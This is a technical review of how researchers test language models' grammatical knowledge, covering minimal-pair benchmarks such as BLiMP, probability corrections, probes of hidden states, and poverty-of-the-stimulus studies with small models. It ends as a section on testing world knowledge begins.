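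No threshold on raw probability can perfectly separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Suppose an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion. Probabilities add up to one, so at most a billion strings can be that probable. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and all but at most a billion of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. This would be true even of a perfect model of how people write.

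Hu and colleagues illustrate the conflict between message and grammar with the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. But GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

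The example also shows how hard it is to match messages. Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", which differ by one letter. But their definition also requires the ungrammatical string to be a likely attempt at the same message, and "The moon emerge" looks more like a failed attempt at "The moon emerges". Simple agreement errors are often ambiguous in this way because changing either the noun or the verb would fix them. If a noun is much more common in the singular than in the plural, the error gets probability from the singular sentence.

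### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used the smallest GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For Chinese they used a small GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, both trained on Chinese text.

If messages largely determine probability, then when a grammatical sentence has a high log-probability, its ungrammatical twin should too. The two log-probabilities were strongly correlated across the five benchmarks tested, which included BLiMP and SyntaxGym. The correlation generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, which was also predicted. Difference in meaning was measured with a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. The first prediction was easy to satisfy because twins share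 almost all their words, so even a model that knew only word frequencies would show the correlation.

The second prediction involves human ratings of single sentences from linguistics papers and a Chinese syntax textbook, made on a seven-point scale. Within a well-matched pair, the effect of the message should cancel out of these ratings too, leaving only the effect of the error. The team first removed the pairs that differed most in wording, including one that matched a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". In the remaining pairs, larger drops in human ratings went with larger drops in log-probability. This is better evidence than the first result, because it shows that the errors that bother people more also lower the probability more. It also partly answers the complaint about double standards, since the people judged one sentence at a time.

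This link should also weaken as the meanings move apart. It did in English, but Hu and colleagues found no clear sign of it in Chinese. They suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in distance, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese model for measuring meaning was worse. The Chinese set was also small, with at most 213 pairs sorted into ten groups by distance, so chance could easily have hidden a trend.

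The third prediction is that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap when the sentences are not compared within their pairs. Hu and colleagues measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored the grammatical sentence higher in roughly 80% of pairs, but the AUC did not exceed 0.75 under any of the five scoring formulas.

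That contrast may look small, partly because 0.75 is the best result from several formulas, but it is clearer in Dutch. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored the Dutch version of BLiMP with and without pairing the sentences, using the average log-probability per token. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 86% of pairs, but the AUC for the same sentences unpaired was only 0.63.

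A model would show this overlap whether its grasp of grammar was good or poor, so the lack of a threshold isn't evidence either way. The framework explains what a minimal pair can isolate, but not how the model arrived at the difference in probability, which could come from a shortcut that happens to fit the pairs. Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can judge a sentence on its own and that raw probability is a poor substitute for this ability.

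### Where the premises fail

The least realistic premise is that each message has one grammatical wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" mean the same thing. Hu and colleagues handle this by treating the choice of wording as part of the message. This makes the premise true by definition, but it also means that a sentence can have an improbable "message" simply because people usually say the same thing another way. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes a similar problem with factual questions, where the most probable string isn't always the best answer because a model may split its probability between spellings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS".

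How common a wording is doesn't affect the comparison within a pair as long as both sentences use the same wording. Some BLiMP paradigms don't meet this condition. "Should Monica ever grin?" is a question, but its ungrammatical counterpart, "Monica should ever grin", has the form of a statement. It is also one letter away from "Monica should never grin", an ordinary sentence. In this framework, the ungrammatical string may get its probability from a more common message. This could partly explain why three of the four original BLiMP models nearly always gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, and it makes their scores weaker evidence that the models lacked the rule.

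Error rates also vary. Suppose one writer in twenty puts "were" after "The key to the cabinets". The correct version is then only 19 times as common as the error, and the gap shrinks from 9.2 nats to about 2.9. A much smaller mismatch between the messages can then make the ungrammatical sentence more probable than the grammatical one. Low accuracy on such pairs may therefore come partly from a model accurately reproducing human errors, which fits GPT-2's 22-point drop on agreement when another noun intervenes. Katzir could reply that a model of competence shouldn't reproduce those errors.

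### Correcting for length and word frequency

Instead of comparing twins, a researcher can try to remove the irrelevant influences from a sentence's score. *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020) describes a line of work by Alexander Clark, Shalom Lappin and colleagues, who argue that probabilistic models can capture much of grammatical knowledge. Their evidence is how well log-probabilities predict people's graded acceptability ratings after a correction for sentence length and word frequency. The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

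SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − Σ log P(w)] / N

Here P(w) is how common each token is regardless of context, and N is the number of tokens. Starting a sentence with "Cordelia" instead of "He" lowers its probability because the name is rarer. If the model gives each word a probability in that position equal to its general frequency, both words contribute zero to SLOR. A word raises the score only when the context makes it more likely than usual, and dividing by N keeps long sentences from accumulating larger totals.

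The evidence on SLOR is less clear. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that Lau, Clark and Lappin found it the best predictor of acceptability, but that it did poorly with the 2019 study's own models. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, SLOR and average log-probability per token separated the sentences best, but neither had an AUC above 0.75.

SLOR fixes in advance how much it corrects for sentence length and word frequency. In 2025, Lindia Tjuatja, Graham Neubig, Tal Linzen and Sophie Hao proposed MORCELA, which estimates the size of both corrections from human acceptability ratings. It predicted the ratings better than SLOR, which corrected too much. Larger models needed a smaller correction for word frequency, apparently because they are better at predicting rare words from context. Because MORCELA is fitted to human ratings, it is useful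 for predicting more ratings but is a less independent test of whether a model has learned what people know. Neither method corrects for how likely a sentence's meaning is. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" would still score poorly after a correction for the frequency of "lettuce", because cabbages can't see.

### Asking the model

The most direct way to get a model's judgment on a single sentence is to ask it whether the sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, did this with two versions of GPT-3 and the early ChatGPT, and gave the same task to 80 people. The people were more accurate, especially on the ungrammatical sentences. The models tended to answer yes regardless of the sentence, and their answers often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

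Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates what it has learned. Answering correctly requires understanding the word "grammatical" and following the instruction, as well as knowing the grammar. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" in training could have learned every rule of English and still fail. Leivada and her co-authors are unconvinced that these extra demands justify discounting the models' errors, since people find the task extremely easy.

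He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They showed the models both sentences of a pair and asked which was better English, "1" or "2". On syntax the models averaged 56.1%, barely above guessing. Comparing the sentences' probabilities gave better results. Training the models as chat assistants significantly raised their accuracy on the questions about grammatical form, so the original low scores were partly due to difficulty answering questions.

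When Hu and others re-ran Dentella and colleagues' 2023 test for a 2024 paper, two larger models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, judged the sentences more accurately than the human participants did. Leivada and her co-authors replied that the test sentences were already online and that the scoring had been lenient with some strange answers. Even so, the low accuracy of three early models no longer supports a general claim that language models can't judge single sentences.

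None of these studies tested the assistants of 2026, which are much stronger than GPT-4. Commercial models did poorly at spotting faulty pairs in benchmarks, which is a reason for caution. But those pairs were disputed items, which are the hardest to judge, so the models could still be highly accurate on clear cases. Correct answers have also become harder to interpret, because the training text probably includes linguistics papers that discuss the standard examples.

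The better method now depends mostly on the model. Asking the model directly may be the only option for a commercial assistant whose probabilities are not public. Probabilities are the better choice for a small model, which can't reliably answer questions.

### Grammaticality inside the model

A third approach is to examine a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer to represent each token and its context before making a prediction. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using only these numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them, so it can't compute complicated grammatical distinctions itself. If it succeeds, the hidden states probably already contained the distinction in a simple form.

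The probe by He and colleagues scored 97% on syntax, compared with 56.1% from asking the model. They treat the probe's score as a measure of competence and the model's answers as a measure of performance. But they trained the probe on labelled pairs from the same benchmarks they tested it on, so it could have learned the particular contrasts in them. They corrected for how well a probe could do with random numbers in place of the hidden states, which guards against some shortcuts but not against learning those contrasts.

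Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the benchmarks out of their probe's training data. They took 50,000 sentences from a newspaper corpus and old books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained the probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token. A language model classified about 94% of the damaged sentences in a sample as ungrammatical.

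The probe then beat the average log-probability on BLiMP and two other English benchmarks, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. This is a surprisingly large step, since BLiMP's errors are much subtler than random deletions. The probe also worked to some extent in languages that it had never seen. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Test | Log-probability | English-trained probe |
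|---|---|---|
| Swedish, single sentences (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch, single sentences (AUC) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian, single sentences (AUC) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian, single sentences (AUC) | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese, single sentences (AUC) | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese, single sentences (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Dutch, pairs (accuracy) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Chinese, pairs (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

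The probe's advantage is clearest on single sentences, where the message interferes most with probability. On the Dutch pairs, where the message mostly cancels out, probability did slightly better. An AUC of 0.65 to 0.83 is still far from cleanly separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probe on pairs of grammatical sentences, one of them implausible, to check that it wasn't just measuring plausibility. The probe was substantially worse than probability at picking the plausible sentence, as a detector of grammar should be. Its scores correlated only weakly with log-probability (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP), and adding log-probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve it.

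Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, put more effort into ruling out such confounds. Their even simpler probe averages the hidden states of the grammatical sentences and those of the ungrammatical ones, then subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe labels a sentence by which side of the midpoint it falls on along that direction. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five points.

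They trained the probe on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It succeeded on 13% of the 67 paradigms in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. In the 40 paradigms where they could check where the signal appeared, it was absent just before the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical and present from that word on. Probes trained on one paradigm often worked on paradigms from unrelated parts of grammar, but were more accurate on closely related ones.

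Li and Kim then tested the main alternative explanations:

- *String probability.* They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, taking the bottom and top fifths. A probe that relied on probability should then fail on other sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
- *Plausibility.* Probes trained on plausible sentences lost about one point on average when the test sentences were implausible.
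- *Acceptability in general.* They found the directions that separate sentences by truth, vividness and similar properties, and removed whatever the grammar direction shared with them. This made almost no difference. Removing the average direction of other grammar probes, as a control, reduced accuracy to chance, so the method can remove a signal that is there.

The grammar probes don't completely separate grammar from these other properties. They succeeded on 56% of the tests of grammar and 11% of the tests of the other properties, so the direction also carries some information about acceptability. Controlling for probability and acceptability affected the smallest models most.

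Both studies weaken the argument that a language model has only probability with which to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Its output is a set of probabilities, as Katzir says, but its hidden states also contain a distinction that tracks grammaticality better than probability does on single sentences. This partly meets what Leivada and colleagues asked for, since a probe can label a sentence without comparing it to the other member of a minimal pair. The labels are still far from reliable, because even in the five models with the strongest signal, Li and Kim's successful probes were right only about two-thirds of the time on English.

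A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to predict words. Li and Kim say they have yet to connect their direction to any representation of sentence structure. A probe can even be less sensitive than probability. On BLiMP pairs, Li and Kim's probe scored up to 13 points lower than probability in small models and up to 7 points higher in large ones. Wang and colleagues' probe did better, probably because they trained a stronger classifier and chose the best layer, while Li and Kim always used the last one.

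For models of the size used in BabyLM, probability remains the more practical measure. Li and Kim's smallest model, Pythia-14m, has about as many parameters as some BabyLM entries and was trained on far more text, yet it gave the weakest signal of the 25 models. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a model can develop such a representation from as many words as a child hears.

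## What a high minimal-pair score shows about competence

The best small model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 86% of BLiMP's pairs. The claim that this score measures grammatical knowledge needs a separate defence. This is a question of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

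Linguists infer grammatical competence, or knowledge of a language, from performance, and try to discount the slips of tired or distracted speakers. A model's test score measures its performance. Competence would have to be something stable inside the model that produces the right preference for every sentence a rule covers, including sentences not in the test.

The inference from score to competence runs roughly as follows:

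1. In most pairs of a paradigm, the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.
2. This happens because of the contrast that the linguists meant to test, and not because of some other difference between the sentences.
3. What the model has learned covers the whole construction, beyond the sentence patterns in the templates.
4. The constructions in the test are a fair sample of English grammar, so a high average means broad competence.

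Researchers who use small models to study children also argue that if a model with no built-in grammar learns a rule from about as many words as a child encounters, then a child could in principle learn it without built-in grammar too.

The score establishes only the first of these. The framework of messages and errors explains why a well-matched pair can isolate an error, but a model could still get the pair right for the wrong reason.

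### Shortcuts

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, looked for ways a model could get items in BLiMP and Zorro right for the wrong reasons. Their main neural model was BabyBERTa, trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. They compared it with two 5-gram models trained on the same transcripts. One counted sequences of words, and the other counted sequences of parts of speech, such as "determiner, noun, verb". They also wrote a simple rule by hand for each paradigm, for example "choose the shorter sentence".

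| | BLiMP | Zorro |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 60.7 | 78.9 |
| 5-gram, words | 50.7 | 63.4 |
| 5-gram, parts of speech | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| At least one 5-gram right | 68.3 | 83.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 84.4 | 94.0 |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 23 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms and on 11 of Zorro's 23. The fourth row looks even worse for BabyBERTa, but it gives the 5-grams two attempts at every pair and needs only one to be correct. Random guessing would score 75% under that rule, so the 68.3% on BLiMP is unimpressive and only the Zorro figure means much.

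The scores on single paradigms are more useful, because they show where local word statistics are enough. The word 5-gram got every pair of the type "had not ever lied" against "had really ever lied" right, presumably because "not ever" is far more common than "really ever". BabyBERTa got 74% of them right. On the two paradigms where another noun comes between the subject and its verb, the 5-gram scored 26% and 28%, because the wrong verb form usually agrees with the nearby noun. A neural model's high score is therefore weak evidence of grammatical knowledge on the first type of pair and much better evidence on the second. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues consider about half of BLiMP's paradigms uninformative for this reason.

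A model could get even the harder agreement pairs right with a rule that ignores structure. The subject is always the first noun in these sentences, so the model could simply make the verb agree with the first noun. That rule would fail on "Behind the cats the dog barks", but the templates include no sentences like it.

The hand-written rules' scores are less damaging than they look. One rule solves Zorro's adjunct islands by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". The researchers could find that rule because they had the labelled pairs, but a language model never sees the labels, and ordinary English text gives it no reason to favour sentences with "the" in that position. BabyBERTa didn't pick up all of these regularities. Rejecting any sentence that contains "ever" solves two of BLiMP's polarity paradigms completely, but BabyBERTa scored only 27% and 20% on them. The rules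 do show that the templates are repetitive, so a thousand pairs built on one pattern amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests of a rule.

Shortcuts that a model could learn from text are a bigger worry, and BabyBERTa seems to have used one on question words and gaps. It scored 91% and 92% on the two paradigms where the correct sentence contained "that", but only 29% and 15% on the two where it contained a question word. The simplest explanation is that it favoured "that" whether or not the sentence had a gap. Because BLiMP tests both directions, the four scores average 57%, little better than chance. If BLiMP had included only the first two paradigms, BabyBERTa would have appeared to know the rule linking question words to gaps.

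Another complaint about BLiMP is that it contains odd sentences. Warstadt and colleagues argue that the oddness affects both sentences in a pair. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues answer that it could interact with the grammatical contrast, and they cite evidence that implausibility can affect people's judgments even when they choose between two sentences. For models, Warstadt and colleagues' argument seems mostly right, because an unlikely message lowers the probability of both sentences. But it fails if the ungrammatical sentence resembles a more sensible one.

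Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that success is more informative than failure in this kind of research. A model can fail for many irrelevant reasons, but if it succeeds without any advantage over a child, that proves a learner can succeed without one. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that this proof is only as reliable as the test used to measure success.

One recommended test set covers 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight handmade, plausible sentences of each type. These sentences form 2,391 minimal pairs. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, did about as well on the pairs as the BabyBERTa models once its scores were corrected for length and word frequency with SLOR. It also came close to a larger neural model trained on 10 million words. However, the trigram model had the advantage of being trained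 on 100 million words, about twenty times as many as BabyBERTa.

Their other comparison is weaker. Human ratings varied by an average of 0.29 standard deviations among the eight sentences of a type, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55. They take this as a sign that the models don't judge sentences as people do. But log-probability changes whenever the vocabulary does, so even a model with perfect grammar would vary more than people. The trigram model scored by raw log-probability varied least, at 0.33, even though it is clearly not the most grammatical of the models.

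### Looking for the rule inside the model

If a model passed each paradigm with a separate trick, it would probably process "these casseroles disgust", "that chair" and "the girls insulted themselves" in largely different ways. A model with some general grasp of agreement should use the same mechanisms for all three. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

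A unit here is one of the numbers in a model's hidden states. For each BLiMP paradigm, the researchers found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences. They did this separately on each half of the pairs, and the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the paradigm. With randomly assigned labels, the overlap was 1%.

They then set the units to zero and tested each model on pairs they had not used to find those units. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed the same number of random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma 3.

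Paradigms from any two of the three agreement categories shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement paradigms shared only 6% to 8% with the rest of BLiMP. Gemma's results were similar in Russian and Chinese, although some agreement categories in those languages stood out much less. Among 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

This is decent evidence against a separate trick for every paradigm, at least in models of this size, but weaker evidence for a rule of agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also located units that respond when a noun or verb is replaced by one that changes only the meaning. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is nearly as much as some kinds of agreement overlap with each other and more than agreement overlaps with other syntax. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any word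 that fits badly with its neighbours. A model could also use shared units to apply a rule like "agree with the first noun", which doesn't involve sentence structure.

The study's results also count against reading BLiMP's 12 category scores as 12 abilities. Paradigms within "quantifiers" or "irregular forms" shared few units, even though each paradigm had a consistent set of its own. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 paradigms. The categories come from linguistic theory, and only some of them correspond to anything these measurements can find in a model, so the average score for "quantifiers" may combine several unrelated skills.

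### Constructions that children rarely hear

Much of BLiMP tests things that turn up constantly in any English text, such as agreement. Linguists who argue about how children learn grammar care more about constructions that are rare or absent in what children hear. These constructions are the basis of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in five steps, here applied to yes/no questions:

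1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones. To turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?", the rule might be "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" or "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front".
2. The sentences that a child hears are too few and too ambiguous to rule out the wrong candidates. Simple questions fit both rules. They differ only on sentences like "The dog that can swim will bark", where the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"
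3. Children settle on the right rule anyway.
4. It is unclear how a learner with no special disposition towards language could do this.
5. So children must be born with biases specific to language that guide them to the right rule.

Critics usually attack the second step. As *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that everything depends on whether children learn things for which they lack the crucial evidence. Chomsky and his co-authors later replied that yes/no questions were only an example for a general audience.

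Counting the decisive sentences hasn't settled the matter. In one count, they made up less than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children, while Yang and colleagues put the rate at 0.22% in their own mixed corpus. If sentences average seven words, the higher rate means about 3,000 examples in 10 million words, which may be enough for some learners and too few for others.

Small models could help here, because researchers can train a network with no built-in grammar on a child's amount of text and see which rule it follows. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. They taught the models to form questions from statements where both rules give the same answer, then tested them on statements where the rules differ. The transformer followed the main-clause rule in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%,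 as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. In the other cases, the models followed the rule that only counts words from the left.

Yang and colleagues note that results on question formation have depended heavily on how researchers set up the task. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, uses minimal pairs to test four phenomena from the poverty-of-the-stimulus literature, with 500 pairs in each of nine subcategories. The phenomena are questions, islands, binding and a restriction on "wanna". English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?", but don't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?"

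They trained models on a mixture that is about three-quarters transcribed speech up to 50 million words and has more written text at 100 million. In one version they removed the sentences that directly show the correct rule for any of the four phenomena. The transformer scores are averages over three seeds:

| Model and training text | Islands | Questions | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
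| 5-gram, 10M words, direct evidence removed | 58.3 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 77.4 |
| Transformer, 10M, direct evidence removed | 68.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
| Transformer, 50M, direct evidence removed | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| Transformer, 100M, child-like | 81.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
| Transformer, 100M, Wikipedia | 77.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 65.7 |
| GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of web text | 95.1 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 43.6 |

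The 10-million-word transformer scores above chance on all four phenomena, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it can generalise from indirect evidence alone. That seems right for islands and, with more text, for binding, since the transformer clearly beats the 5-gram on these and improves as its training text grows. The evidence is less persuasive for questions, where the 5-gram does better than the transformer and the transformer gets slightly worse with more child-like text. It is also less persuasive for "wanna", where the 5-gram does equally well at 10 million words, so word frequencies may explain much of the score. GPT-2 scores below chance on "wanna", probably because the word is so rare in written text.

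Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. At 50 million words, the transformer averaged 66.9% with it and 69.0% without it. This counts against the view that scarce direct evidence holds a learner back, but it doesn't show which sentences the model did learn from.

Children seem to get further on the same amount of language. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children aged about four and a half to six formed questions correctly 80% of the time, and six-year-olds interpreted reflexives correctly 89% of the time. The children were producing sentences or acting them out, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with scores for choosing between two strings. But children also improved faster. Their accuracy on questions rose from 38% to 80% within a couple of years, while the transformer stayed near chance across a tenfold increase in text.

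Results on PoSH-Bench also give a direct reason to doubt that a BLiMP average measures grammar in general. Yang and colleagues tried three ways to give their 10-million-word transformer a helpful learning bias: training it first on nested brackets, steering its attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence, and making it favour recent words early in training. Steering attention gave the highest averages on BLiMP and Zorro, followed by favouring recent words. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were much smaller and less consistent, and each method helped with different constructions. A gain on BLiMP therefore doesn't guarantee a gain on the constructions that matter most to this debate.

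### Gaps that rescue other gaps

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, chose harder cases involving islands. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because the gap after "talking to" is inside an island. Without "you", the sentence is grammatical, because a second gap after "annoy" makes the first one, called a parasitic gap, acceptable. Across-the-board movement is similar. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical because both halves of the coordination have a gap, and adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

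The test compared the surprisal of "soon" with that of "you" or another object in 8,064 generated sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. GPT-3 scored highest, at 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. None of the other six models scored above 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on across-the-board movement. Those six included models trained on CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children, on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, and on far larger collections.

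Scores so far below 50% suggest a strong preference unrelated to the rule, perhaps because "you" is much more common than "soon". Lan and colleagues therefore also used a less strict test. A model passes if it favours the gap more after "who" earlier in the sentence than after "that", whichever word it prefers overall. GPT-3 and GPT-J, another very large model, did well on this test. The transformer trained on Wikipedia, with text equivalent to about eight years of a child's experience, still failed on parasitic gaps.

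The failure could lie in the text or in the network. To find out, they added 200 simple examples of these constructions to the Wikipedia text and trained the transformer again:

| | Parasitic gaps, before | After | Across-the-board, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap preferred outright | 1.3 | 5.3 | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| "Who" raises the preference for a gap | 14.4 | 65.5 | 56.7 | 97.2 |

Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that the network could learn more from richer text, so the poverty of the stimulus at least partly explains its limits. The result comes from one seed, and the added sentences share the opening "I know who John" with the test sentences, although they are structurally simpler. If only 200 sentences among 90 million tokens change the outcome this much, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for these constructions depends on children hearing almost no sentences like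 these.

Large models no longer have difficulty with English parasitic gaps. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports near-perfect judgments of them from GPT-4. A neural network can therefore handle the construction, but GPT-4 was trained on far more language than a child could hear.

### Whether the models refute the argument

Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Generative linguists had long maintained that a learner needs strong inborn constraints because the space of possible grammars is otherwise too large to search. Language models start with an enormous space of possibilities and no grammatical principles, learn only by predicting text, and end up producing complex, novel, grammatical sentences. Piantadosi accepts that they see much more text than a child does, but he thinks they may use much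 of it to learn word meanings and facts about the world, because the rules of syntax contain comparatively little information. On this view, the amount of text a large model needs is a poor guide to how much is needed to learn grammar.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald make a more modest case in a 2025 article. They treat language models as working proofs of concept for a kind of learner that many linguists had dismissed, one that acquires grammar gradually from use and without hard rules. They don't think the models replace linguistic theory. Neural networks learn some things more easily than others, so what they learn easily from realistic text is informative about how language can be learned. This answers some critics' objection that a network's success with language is uninformative because networks can approximate almost anything.

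Bazin and colleagues argue that BabyLM and related work do not support the claim of refutation. They reviewed models trained on 100 million words or fewer and found none that consistently reached human levels on syntactic benchmarks. The models did worse when the test targeted the disputed constructions. In the first BabyLM Challenge, most entries also favoured surface patterns over syntactic ones on a test called MSGS. MSGS trains a model on labels that fit both a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical rule, then checks which rule the model applies to new sentences. The winning model, trained on 100 million words, scored only 0.10 on a scale from −1 (always using the surface rule) to 1 (always using the grammatical rule).

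Bazin and colleagues also question how child-like the training is, since a model may make ten passes over text that a child would hear once. The organisers of the early challenges justified repetition by pointing out that people can remember what they heard and learn from it again. Bazin and colleagues consider this a strong assumption that nobody has defended.

They also say clearly that the results don't vindicate Chomsky. A model's failure doesn't prove that learning without inborn grammar is impossible, since a better model might succeed. Results from BabyLM support this caution. RecursiveGPT scores seven points higher on BLiMP than the GPT-2 baseline, with the same 10 million words and the same limit on passes through the data, so the difference comes from the learner. A low score from any one network is therefore a poor measure of what the text contains.

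The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Piantadosi is right that large language models have disproved the claim that no general-purpose learner could ever acquire English grammar from text. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns what a child can learn from a child's experience, and Bazin and colleagues have the stronger case on that question for now. The results on islands and binding count somewhat against the argument, and those on question formation and parasitic gaps hardly at all. Futrell and Mahowald's position holds up best because it treats the models as a proof of concept, which doesn't require them to match a five-year-old.

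A convincing result would need a model that trains on at most 50 million words, sees them only a few times, and passes tests of the disputed constructions that a 5-gram model fails. Even then, defenders of the result would have to show that the model's architecture doesn't happen to favour language-like patterns. Lan and colleagues point out that engineers developed these networks over decades partly by checking how well they handled language, so nobody can assume that the networks are neutral.

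### The effect of child-directed speech

Evidence is inconsistent on whether small models learn better from speech to children than from an encyclopedia, as one might expect if they learned as children do. Bazin and colleagues report that Francesca Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Models trained on either source scored 61% on both BLiMP and Zorro, even though Zorro uses child-directed vocabulary. The winner of BabyLM's 10-million-word track in 2025 had no child-directed speech in its training text.

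Yang and colleagues find an advantage for child-like text, but it comes largely from the "wanna" pairs. At 50 million words, their transformer averages 66.9% after training on child-like text and 61.9% after training on Wikipedia. Without the "wanna" pairs, it averages about 64% after child-like text and 65% after Wikipedia. In their statistical analysis, child-like text also has an advantage on question formation, but the transformer's raw scores there are higher after Wikipedia at every size.

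Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn differently, because a model of the infant learner should respond to the conditions infants learn in, and these models hardly do. The inference is weaker than it looks, because it is unclear how much children depend on being spoken to. Bazin and colleagues acknowledge that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little child-directed speech. Transcripts also leave out much of what might make such speech useful, including intonation, gestures and the object the parent is holding up. A model trained on the words alone can't show whether those things help.

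## EWoK and the testing of world knowledge

Text represents the world unevenly because people mostly write about what seems worth mentioning. For example, "black sheep" is a stock phrase and "white sheep" is not, although most sheep are white. A model trained to predict text learns these habits along with the facts. When it gives one sentence a higher probability than another, that sentence may describe something more plausible, or it may just be something people say more often.

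In tests of grammar, how often people express a message is a confound that a well-matched pair cancels out. A test of world knowledge can't simply cancel it, because people write about events partly because such events happen. The test has to separate what is plausible from what is only written about often.

### Impossible and unlikely events

Early attempts to estimate plausibility relied on word counts. One measure, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts, was pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

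PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

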